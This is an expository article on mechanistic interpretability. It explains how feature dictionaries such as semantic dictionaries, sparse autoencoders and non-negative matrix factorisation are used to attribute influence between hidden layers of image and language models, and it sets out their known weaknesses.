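# Attribution between internal layers of neural networks using learned feature dictionaries

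## Hidden layers and the limits of explaining outputs by inputs

A neural network computes its output through a sequence of layers. An image classifier, for example, takes in the colour values of pixels and produces a score for each category. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their values have no labels. Methods for attribution between hidden layers estimate how much an item in an earlier layer contributed to an item in a later layer on a given input. Most of these methods rely on a feature dictionary, a set of directions or learned units that people can use to describe a layer, each with a label or examples of what activates it. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Early versions appeared in 2018 in interactive tools for image classifiers. Researchers now apply the same idea to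 language models and show the results in diagrams called attribution graphs.

### What a hidden layer contains

For a given input, each unit in a hidden layer outputs one number, its activation. A layer's activations, in a fixed order, form its activation vector. A layer with a thousand units therefore has a thousand-dimensional activation space, and every input corresponds to a point in it. A neuron is a unit built into the network's architecture and corresponds to one axis of the space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Researchers call a direction, or a learned unit that reads from and writes to such directions, a feature when they treat it as having a single meaning.

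Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture the activations of each hidden layer in an image network as a cube. The network runs the same set of detectors at every position in the image, so two sides of the cube correspond to position and the third to the detector, or channel. Each cell is one neuron, meaning one detector at one position. A column through all the channels at one position shows everything the layer detected there, and a slice through one channel shows where that detector fired. Their examples come from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), an image classifier with 1,000 output classes.

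Transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a different layout. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and each layer then adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions: a head reads from the stream at some tokens and adds a result to the stream at another. The second comes from the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which treats each position separately. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a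 second matrix. In the original transformer that function is ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Apart from a rescaling step, the whole layer comes to this:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier heads and blocks have added, so an activation can be split into contributions from earlier parts of the model. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all their results must pass through the same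 vector.

In a transformer, "hidden layer" can mean either the residual stream at some depth or the neurons inside an MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this difference affects which units it makes sense to interpret. ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, so the neuron axes have a special role in the computation and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron means. The residual stream has no special axes. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. Its individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and researchers who want meaningful units there have to look for directions instead.

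They usually do this with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation vector into another description, such as a list of feature strengths. The decoder converts that description back into an activation vector that usually only approximates the original.

### From pixels to detectors

The older way to explain a classifier's decision is to relate its output directly to its input, without examining the hidden layers. The best-known result of this approach is the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influence the score for a class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed these maps from the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly.

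The reasoning behind saliency maps starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any particular image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradients of the class score with respect to each pixel. The saliency map displays the absolute size of these gradients, taking the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. The whole map can be computed with one backward pass, the same procedure used in training.

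These maps do carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into object outlines and entered the result in a 2013 competition on locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, with a network trained only on image labels, which don't give an object's position. The winner, which had trained on the location task, had an error rate of 29.9%.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* names two weaknesses of traditional saliency maps. First, they explain outputs in terms of individual pixels. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value shifts with brightness and contrast, and it is very far from a concept such as a breed of dog. Second, each map covers only one class at a time, offers no way to examine a particular point further, and leaves out the hidden layers, so it doesn't show the steps between the pixels and the answer.

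Input attribution can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues review findings that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods are insensitive to the network's parameters, a serious defect in an explanation of that network. Others give a different explanation after the input is transformed in a way that has no effect on the model. They consider input attribution useful for debugging and first checks, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

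For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a saliency map might highlight the region around the head, which suggests that those pixels mattered for "Labrador". The 2018 article instead attributes the score to detectors in a hidden layer. It pairs each detector with a picture of what activates it (a "semantic dictionary") and estimates how much the floppy-ear detector, for example, contributed to the Labrador score. The floppy-ear detector's activation can in turn be attributed to detectors in earlier layers, so the explanation becomes a chain from those detectors to the floppy-ear detector to the Labrador score. In the article's interface, clicking a channel shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it and the channels in higher layers that it most supports.

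Following the chain through the hidden layers can distinguish computations that would probably look the same in a heatmap. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that InceptionV1 recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Over several layers each pathway inhibits the other, and the network then combines them into neurons that respond to a head in either orientation. They point out that the network could instead have used a much cruder detector for eyes, fur and snout jumbled together in any arrangement. Both designs could easily highlight the same pixels, since both depend on the eyes, fur and snout, so telling them apart requires examining the connections between hidden units.

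### Why neurons make poor units

All of this assumes that a hidden unit has a meaning that people can state. Olah and colleagues report, after thousands of hours of study, that neurons in InceptionV1 are typically understandable, although they acknowledge that many researchers doubt this. InceptionV1 is also a favourable case, since it was chosen for the 2018 article because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Even this network has exceptions, such as the neuron labelled 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property common to all three.

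A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations, and the weight alone is not enough to determine which of them the network uses.

Language models are worse in this respect. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), reports that neurons corresponding to clean features are rare in large language models. A forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%. This may be partly due to GPT-4's explanations, since a neuron can have a single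 meaning that is hard to state briefly. Studying larger components such as attention heads does not avoid the problem, because attention heads are polysemantic too, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more features than they have neurons. If each feature has its own direction and these directions are all perpendicular, reading one feature picks up nothing from the others. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, in which an active feature also registers as slight activity in features whose directions overlap with its own.

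The smallest example puts two features on one axis in opposite directions, so the activation equals the first feature minus the second. If the first has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, the activation is 0.8. Applying ReLU to the activation correctly gives 0.8 for the first feature, and applying it to the negative of the activation correctly gives 0 for the second. If the second is also present, at 0.5, the activation falls to 0.3 and both readings are wrong. The scheme works as long as the two features seldom occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show that as the features become rarer, the share of variance that ReLU fails to recover shrinks towards zero, while any linear readout misses at least half.

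Small networks learn such arrangements during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress 20 artificial features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the end. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest, as a linear model does. When most features were absent on most inputs, it stored additional features at angles to each other, beginning with opposite pairs like the one above.

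The same process seems to occur in InceptionV1, a working model. One layer has a neuron that responds to cars, with car windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In* describes how the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in an image, later layers can still tell them apart.

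Researchers have not settled whether superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class this explanation as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose although the network had enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen. If two features at right angles in a layer of two neurons are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere. Both explanations imply looking for directions instead of reading neurons one by one, but they differ on how many directions there are. If rotation alone explained these neurons, a layer of a thousand neurons would need at most a thousand feature directions. Under superposition it could need many times more, and the dictionary would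 then have to be larger than the layer it describes.

### Naming units and measuring influence

The statement that a floppy-ear detector raised the Labrador score combines the claim that the unit detects floppy ears with the claim that its activity made a certain difference to the score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises separate doubts about its own tools on these two points, since neurons may not keep a consistent meaning across images and existing attribution methods may not be trustworthy. Work on language models has the same division. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say their team at Anthropic first identifies features and then describes how the features interact to produce the output.

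Either the attribution or the label can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose the attribution is accurate and the unit resembles neuron 4e:55, but the researcher has seen only its cat pictures and labels it "cat face". On a photograph of a car, the method will correctly find that the unit contributed to the answer, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network detected a cat's face in the car. Now suppose the floppy-ear detector is labelled correctly and is active on a photograph of a dog, but the Labrador score depends almost entirely on the texture of the fur. A faulty method can still attribute much of the score to the detector. Switching off the unit and measuring the change in the score would expose the attribution error but not the labelling error, because a unit's label has no effect on how much the output changes.

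## How a feature dictionary gives meaning to a hidden layer

### Pictures for a network's own neurons

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a semantic dictionary, which pairs each neuron in a layer with a picture and lists the neurons by how strongly they are active. Software makes each picture by adjusting an image until the neuron responds strongly. When a user points to a position in a photograph, the article's companion code, written for a visualisation library called Lucid, shows the four strongest channels there. Over a dog's head, the user might see a floppy ear, a snout and fur instead of channel numbers.

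The article uses optimised images to avoid spurious correlations, since a photograph that activates a dog detector may also contain grass. However, *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) cites a later experiment by Borowski and colleagues in which strongly activating photographs helped people more than synthetic images did.

A semantic dictionary adds pictures to units that the network already has. It doesn't search for better units, so polysemantic neurons get entries too. The article points out that the method works with any basis, meaning any set of directions used as a layer's axes. The Lucid tutorial mentions rotating the activation space to try to disentangle the neurons.

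The article also argues for explaining features with example pictures rather than words. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some patterns are familiar but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, and a network may learn others that people have no concept for. For language models, the equivalent of these pictures is a set of text passages that activate the feature.

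### Dictionaries learned from activations

Matrix factorisation can find feature directions that match no single neuron, but Sharkey and colleagues note that such methods can't identify more directions than the layer has dimensions, and superposition implies that there are more. The usual tool for language models is therefore the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of many. It has two steps, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write as follows:

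z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant (the bias) for each feature, and applies a selection rule, σ, that sets most of the results to zero. This gives z, the list of feature strengths. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds these directions, each scaled by its feature's strength, to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. For example, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors of 512 numbers with 8,192 features, of which 64 to 256 are active at a time.

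In the standard version, training minimises this quantity over a large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α (z₁ + z₂ + … )

The squared distance between h and ĥ penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of the strengths, weighted by α, is the sparsity penalty. Training usually holds every decoder direction at length one, because the SAE could otherwise lower the sparsity penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions.

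For example, a layer of two neurons might have a dictionary of three features: A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 of A plus 1.6 of B, and it also equals 2 of C. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty favours C alone because its total strength is 2, compared with 2.8 for A and B together. The loss doesn't measure whether the network processes this activation as one thing or two.

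Suppose the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction, giving 1.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.0 for C. The outcome then depends on the rule for selecting features.

| Selection rule | Strengths of A, B and C | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) |
| ReLU, bias of −1.6 | 0, 0, 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |
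| JumpReLU, threshold of 1.8 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |

With ReLU, a negative bias removes A and B but also shrinks C, although training can offset some of the shrinkage with larger encoder weights. TopK keeps the k largest values unchanged, which fixes the number of active features and makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each feature and keeps any value above it unchanged.

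Most activations don't fit this neatly. With TopK, the activation (1.5, 0.2) becomes 1.5 of A, and the 0.2 is lost. In large models, these losses add up. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### What "the meaning of a feature" can refer to

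A feature's meaning can refer to the inputs that activate it, its effect on later layers, or the label people give it. These can differ because the encoder determines what activates a feature, while the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to examine both the input and output sides. Comparing a feature's encoder direction with token embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate it, and comparing its decoder direction with the model's output weights shows which tokens it makes more likely. A feature may be interpretable on only one side. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, similarly separates features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output.

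Researchers usually name features based on what activates them. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), so researchers leave most of the labelling to a language model. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure. Researchers sample texts from across the range of a feature's activations and ask the model for a description of 10 to 20 tokens. To score the description, they use it to simulate the feature's activations and calculate how well the simulated activations correlate with the real ones.

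Feature labels can be badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an existing method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to match that label failed to activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Scores don't always reveal such errors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes scoring that depends too much on recall, the share of a feature's activations that the label covers, so a broad label can score well even when it is inaccurate. There are also no known correct labels to check against, and *DECODE* notes that different labelling models often give contradictory labels for the same feature.

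Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they also report many mistakes in their own labels. Some came from a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. (Their features belong to transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP block's output instead of rebuilding an activation, but the labelling problem is the same.) One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. From text examples, the researchers thought it represented sums ending in 5, because of what came after the places where it was active. Researchers can fully check the label of an arithmetic feature like this one by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where the feature is active.

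The wrong label fits the feature's effect, because the feature directly raises the scores of answers ending in 5. But it doesn't fit the feature's inputs, because 7 + 8 also ends in 5 and activates a different feature.

When the model adds two numbers, a feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number. The inputs for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. If a feature fires on both of the first two pairs, whose sums end in 5, it must also fire on at least one of the other two, whose sums don't. The model therefore can't detect "ends in 5" in a single step from the separate digits. It needs an intermediate step, which features such as "6 + 9" provide.

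In another test, the same team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature fired on only some. Features also tended to become less general as the dictionary grew. "Say during" is a reasonable name for an effect that several features share, but it doesn't describe when any one of them is active.

### Splitting and absorption

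The "during" result is a case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a cat feature that splits into separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. They note that researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Each specific feature may be meaningful, and a smaller dictionary would capture less of the computation. But anyone who wants to trace "cat" through the network has to group the specific features together. Ameisen and colleagues do this by hand, and say that it is laborious and probably loses information.

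In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, a feature for words beginning with "e" stays off for "elephant" because a specific elephant feature also encodes the first letter.

The sparsity penalty can cause one feature to absorb another. Suppose the activation for "elephant" contains one unit of a "begins with e" direction and one unit of a perpendicular elephant direction. Two separate features rebuild it with a total strength of 2. If the elephant feature points halfway between the two directions instead, it can rebuild the activation equally well on its own with a strength of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The network's activation still carries the information that the word begins with "e", but an attribution based on this dictionary would assign that information to the elephant feature.

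### Discovered or constructed

These problems raise the question of whether an SAE finds features that the network has or makes units that suit the SAE's own training. If there were one correct list of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

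Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that researchers would have accepted as meaningful.

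Earlier results had suggested more agreement between training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), by Braun and colleagues, reports that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose explain that earlier findings of more than 90% overlap on GPT-2 came from smaller dictionaries that used ReLU. In their own tests, overlap was higher with ReLU than with TopK, and lower in larger dictionaries.

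The share of features that recur across training runs can depend heavily on how many are active at a time. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs from three seeds on an even smaller Pythia model. About 64% of features recurred in all three runs when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3% when 256 were. Most features in the last group hardly ever activated, but even among the others only about 16% recurred. The researchers could predict fairly well from a single run which features would recur. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with close neighbours were more likely to recur, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be more stable.

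Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because it uses decoder directions alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes requiring both encoder and decoder to match as the stricter measure.

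The unstable features mattered much less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable features, to make up for their lower frequency, and still did less damage to both. The unstable features' automatic labels were more likely to mention fragments of words. Although their individual directions differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. The runs seem to describe that region with different sets of directions, much as two people can use different pairs of axes to describe positions on the same tabletop.

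This makes the disagreement between seeds less damaging, but stability across seeds doesn't prove that the features are really in the model. All these SAEs have the same objective and could share its distortions, since absorption lowers the penalty whatever the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on untrained language models, with random weights, still received plausible automatic labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

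Barez and colleagues leave open whether "true" features exist to be recovered, and recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. That seems the safest reading for individual features. The case that an SAE discovers structure already in the network is stronger for features that recur in nearly every run, and for the regions that unstable features cover together.

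### Which units people find easier to read

Even a constructed dictionary could be easier to understand than neurons. Colin and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier, using dictionaries from matrix factorisation instead of SAEs. For each of 80 neurons, they extracted a direction from the images that activated it most. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

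People chose correctly 83.5% of the time for dictionary directions and 78.8% for neurons. They might have relied on broad categories, for example noticing that only one set contained animals. A second experiment was therefore designed to match the categories across the two sets, and the gap widened, with 85.1% correct for directions and 76.2% for neurons. In a third experiment, which added synthetic images, the scores were 80.0% and 74.1%. The advantage of dictionary directions was larger in deeper layers.

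The team recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed its checks, so the evidence for this task is fairly solid. But the gain is modest, and Colin and colleagues call the task a loose proxy for interpretability because people can group images correctly without being able to explain what the images have in common. For language models, they cite a much smaller comparison in which one researcher scored 162 features and found dictionary features substantially more interpretable than neurons.

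### Features that are active and features that matter

To find the features behind a behaviour, researchers often look for those whose activations correlate with it. This can mislead even when every feature is labelled correctly. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, but the output depends only on the first. Both can correlate perfectly with the output, even though changing the second has no effect on it.

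Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this happens in practice. Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An activation-based method ranked one feature first for this kind of task, but setting that feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results support the same conclusion.

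Gradients and linear probes can both be used to predict whether ablating a feature will raise or lower the score of the answer. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases where the ablation had an effect. Predictions from a linear probe, which estimates the output from the feature's activation, had the right sign in only 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It also used only the last token position, and many features whose ablation had an effect were active only at earlier positions. On new prompts, sets of features chosen by gradients had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation.

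A feature's effect may also vary with context. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output scores. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features that carried static information, such as facts, had more orderly effects than features involved in operations that depend on context.

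Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features tied to a single word, whose labels are in little doubt. In 178 of 208 layer tests, ablating these features lowered the model's score for their word significantly more than ablating comparable features did. The result still depended on the family of SAEs. On Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with GemmaScope. With a third family, LlamaScope, the word almost always returned to near its original rank after the ablation, but this contrast is harder to interpret because the LlamaScope dictionaries are for different language models. Cho and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their ablations whenever they switch to another family of SAEs, even on the same model.

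## Reducing a hidden layer to fewer units

A layer can be too large to read even when its labels are good. An image network layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels, for example, has 98,000 neurons, each with its own activation and attribution. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* considers slicing this cube of activations by position, by channel or by neuron, and finds serious drawbacks in all three approaches.

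Slicing by position adds up the contributions of all channels at each position in the image. The result might show that the dog's head mattered, but not whether the network relied on the ear, the snout or the fur. Large effects can also cancel out in the sum. If a floppy-ear detector raises the Labrador score by 3 and another detector at the same position lowers it by 3, the total is zero and the position looks irrelevant.

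Slicing by channel has the opposite problem, since it shows that the floppy-ear detector mattered but not where in the image it was active. There are also hundreds of channels, and going through the many that affect the output only slightly would take hours. Individual neurons preserve both the detector and the position, but nobody can examine tens of thousands of them for each photograph.

A better division is possible because many channels and positions are active together, and people can treat each such group as one unit. Others are barely active and can be left out of an overview.

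### Non-negative matrix factorisation

The article finds such groups with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The cube is first flattened into a matrix A, with one row for each position and one column for each channel. An algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ S G

Each row of G is a group, which is a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of S gives the strength of every group at one position. The algorithm minimises the sum of the squared differences between A and S G, while keeping all entries of S and G non-negative.

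For example, a layer might have four positions and three channels, which detect floppy ears, fur and a ball. In this example, two groups are enough to describe the activations exactly. Group 1 is (1, 1, 0), meaning ear and fur in equal amounts, and group 2 is (0, 0, 1), meaning ball alone.

| Position | Ear | Fur | Ball | Strength of group 1 | Strength of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
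| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the layer with 98,000 neurons, six groups would each need 196 strengths and 500 channel weights, or 4,176 numbers in total. An interface can show each group as a heatmap of its strengths and a picture of what its mixture of channels detects, so people would look at six items instead of the numbers.

Two groups can rebuild the small example exactly because ear and fur always occur in the same proportion. If the first row were (2, 1, 0) instead, the best two groups would rebuild the first two rows as about (1.9, 1.2, 0) and (1.2, 0.7, 0). Both positions would then have the same ratio of ear to fur, even though their real ratios differ.

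The ban on negative numbers suits networks that use ReLU, whose activations are never negative. It also means groups can only be added together. Without it, a factorisation could describe an ear as a large amount of one group minus some of another, which is harder to picture. The constraint makes the approximation less accurate for a given number of groups. The article justifies this by saying that the groups seem more independent and meaningful, which is a judgement from experience, not a measurement.

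NMF doesn't always have a single solution. For example, it can describe the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly either by making each row its own group or by mixing the groups (1, 0) and (0, 1). Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also note in *CRAFT* that finding the best factorisation is computationally hard. The usual algorithm alternates between improving the strengths and improving the groups, and it can settle on a solution that isn't the best. As with SAEs trained from different seeds, a group that looks meaningful may belong to only one of several workable descriptions.

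### What the groups should preserve

The matrix can contain attributions instead of activations. Suppose three channels have the values below at one position in a photograph of a Labrador. The gradient is the rate at which the Labrador score rises as the channel's activation rises. The attribution here is the activation multiplied by the gradient, the simple method that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses.

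| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Floppy ear | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Thick tail | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Because the algorithm minimises squared error, it prioritises preserving large numbers. Factorising activations therefore favours grass, which the network detected most strongly. Factorising gradients favours the tail, which is absent but would raise the score if it appeared. Factorising attributions favours the ear, the only one of the three that contributed to this score. A factorisation can also balance these aims.

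The main groups in the article come from activations, so they summarise what the network detected. A group can therefore be prominent without having influenced the answer. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so NMF can't be applied to them without some adjustment.

A later article, *Understanding RL Vision*, combines NMF with attribution in a network trained to play the video game CoinRun. It computes attributions from a hidden layer to the value function, the network's estimate of how well the game will go. The resulting features detect objects in the game, and the article's interface shows which of them raise or lower that estimate.

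### Making the groups of two layers fit together

Groups computed separately for two layers may not match. An earlier layer might have a single fur group even though fur on the head supports one group in the later layer and fur on the body supports another. Attribution from the fur group would then mix the two effects.

To avoid this, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the later layer's groups to divide up the earlier layer's activations. Suppose the later groups are "head" and "body", and a fur channel has an activation of 2 at each of two positions. At the first position, its attributions to head and body are 3 and 1, so the activation splits in the same proportion, into 1.5 and 0.5. At the second position, the attributions are 0 and 4, so it splits into 0 and 2. This turns the fur column into two columns, one for the head and one for the body.

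NMF then runs on this wider matrix. The two positions had identical fur activations, but their rows now differ, so NMF can put them in different groups. Summing the two fur columns then expresses the groups in terms of the original channels.

The split uses the absolute value of each attribution, so a neuron that strongly suppresses "head" is treated like one that strongly supports it, and the two could end up in the same group. The article says this may not be the best way to define compatible groups and that later work will probably replace it.

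### Groups for one image or for many

These groups describe a single image. The article says that they would not be effective for another image, so each image needs a new factorisation. This keeps the number of groups small, but a group from one image has no fixed counterpart in another, so it is hard to tell whether the network uses the same steps for both.

CRAFT, a method by Fel and colleagues, factorises many images together. It collects the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops. It averages each crop's activations over all positions, so each row of the matrix now represents a crop. NMF then produces a "concept bank", a reusable set of directions. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the bank fixed and solves only for the strengths.

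For the class "chain saw", the concepts appear to include the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT may also help explain why ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts look like dirt and ski pants, which are both common in training photographs of people shovelling.

CRAFT can also divide a concept that is hard to understand. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This connects concepts in two layers, but only because they occur in the same crops. Unlike the attribution-based split, it doesn't measure whether the earlier concept contributed to the later one.

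Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. In a test with huskies and wolves, designed to reveal a bias in the classifier, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who had seen none, compared with 1.34 times for the best heatmap method. CRAFT's advantage over heatmaps almost disappeared in a task with leaves (1.15 against 1.13). In a third task, with two fox species, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were only 0.87 times as accurate as people who had seen none. Concepts can therefore help a great deal when the classifier relies on something people can recognise, but they don't help reliably.

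Colin and colleagues also used CRAFT to find the dictionary directions that they compared with neurons. Besides testing people, they removed each direction or neuron for the 300 images that activated it most. Removing directions lowered the class score more than removing neurons did, except in the earliest block of layers. This is evidence that the network uses the directions, although the comparison is uneven because a direction can combine many neurons.

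### Fewer dimensions or fewer active units

NMF and SAEs both make a layer easier to read. NMF, as used here, reduces the number of dimensions by replacing hundreds of channels with a few groups, and the same groups describe every position or crop. An SAE instead reduces the number of units active at once, although its dictionary is usually larger than the layer.

In language models, the dictionary has far more features than are active on any one token. The biggest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million transcoder features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. A person could read the active features for one token, though not the whole dictionary.

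Suppose a layer of 500 channels represents 400 kinds of object, each with its own direction, and every image contains one object. If the layer is reduced to ten groups, they can't represent all 400 directions separately, so many kinds of object have to share a group or be left out. Reducing dimensions therefore tends to lose rare features and to merge features that usually occur together, even if later layers use them separately. A sparse dictionary with 400 features can instead describe each image with a single active feature.

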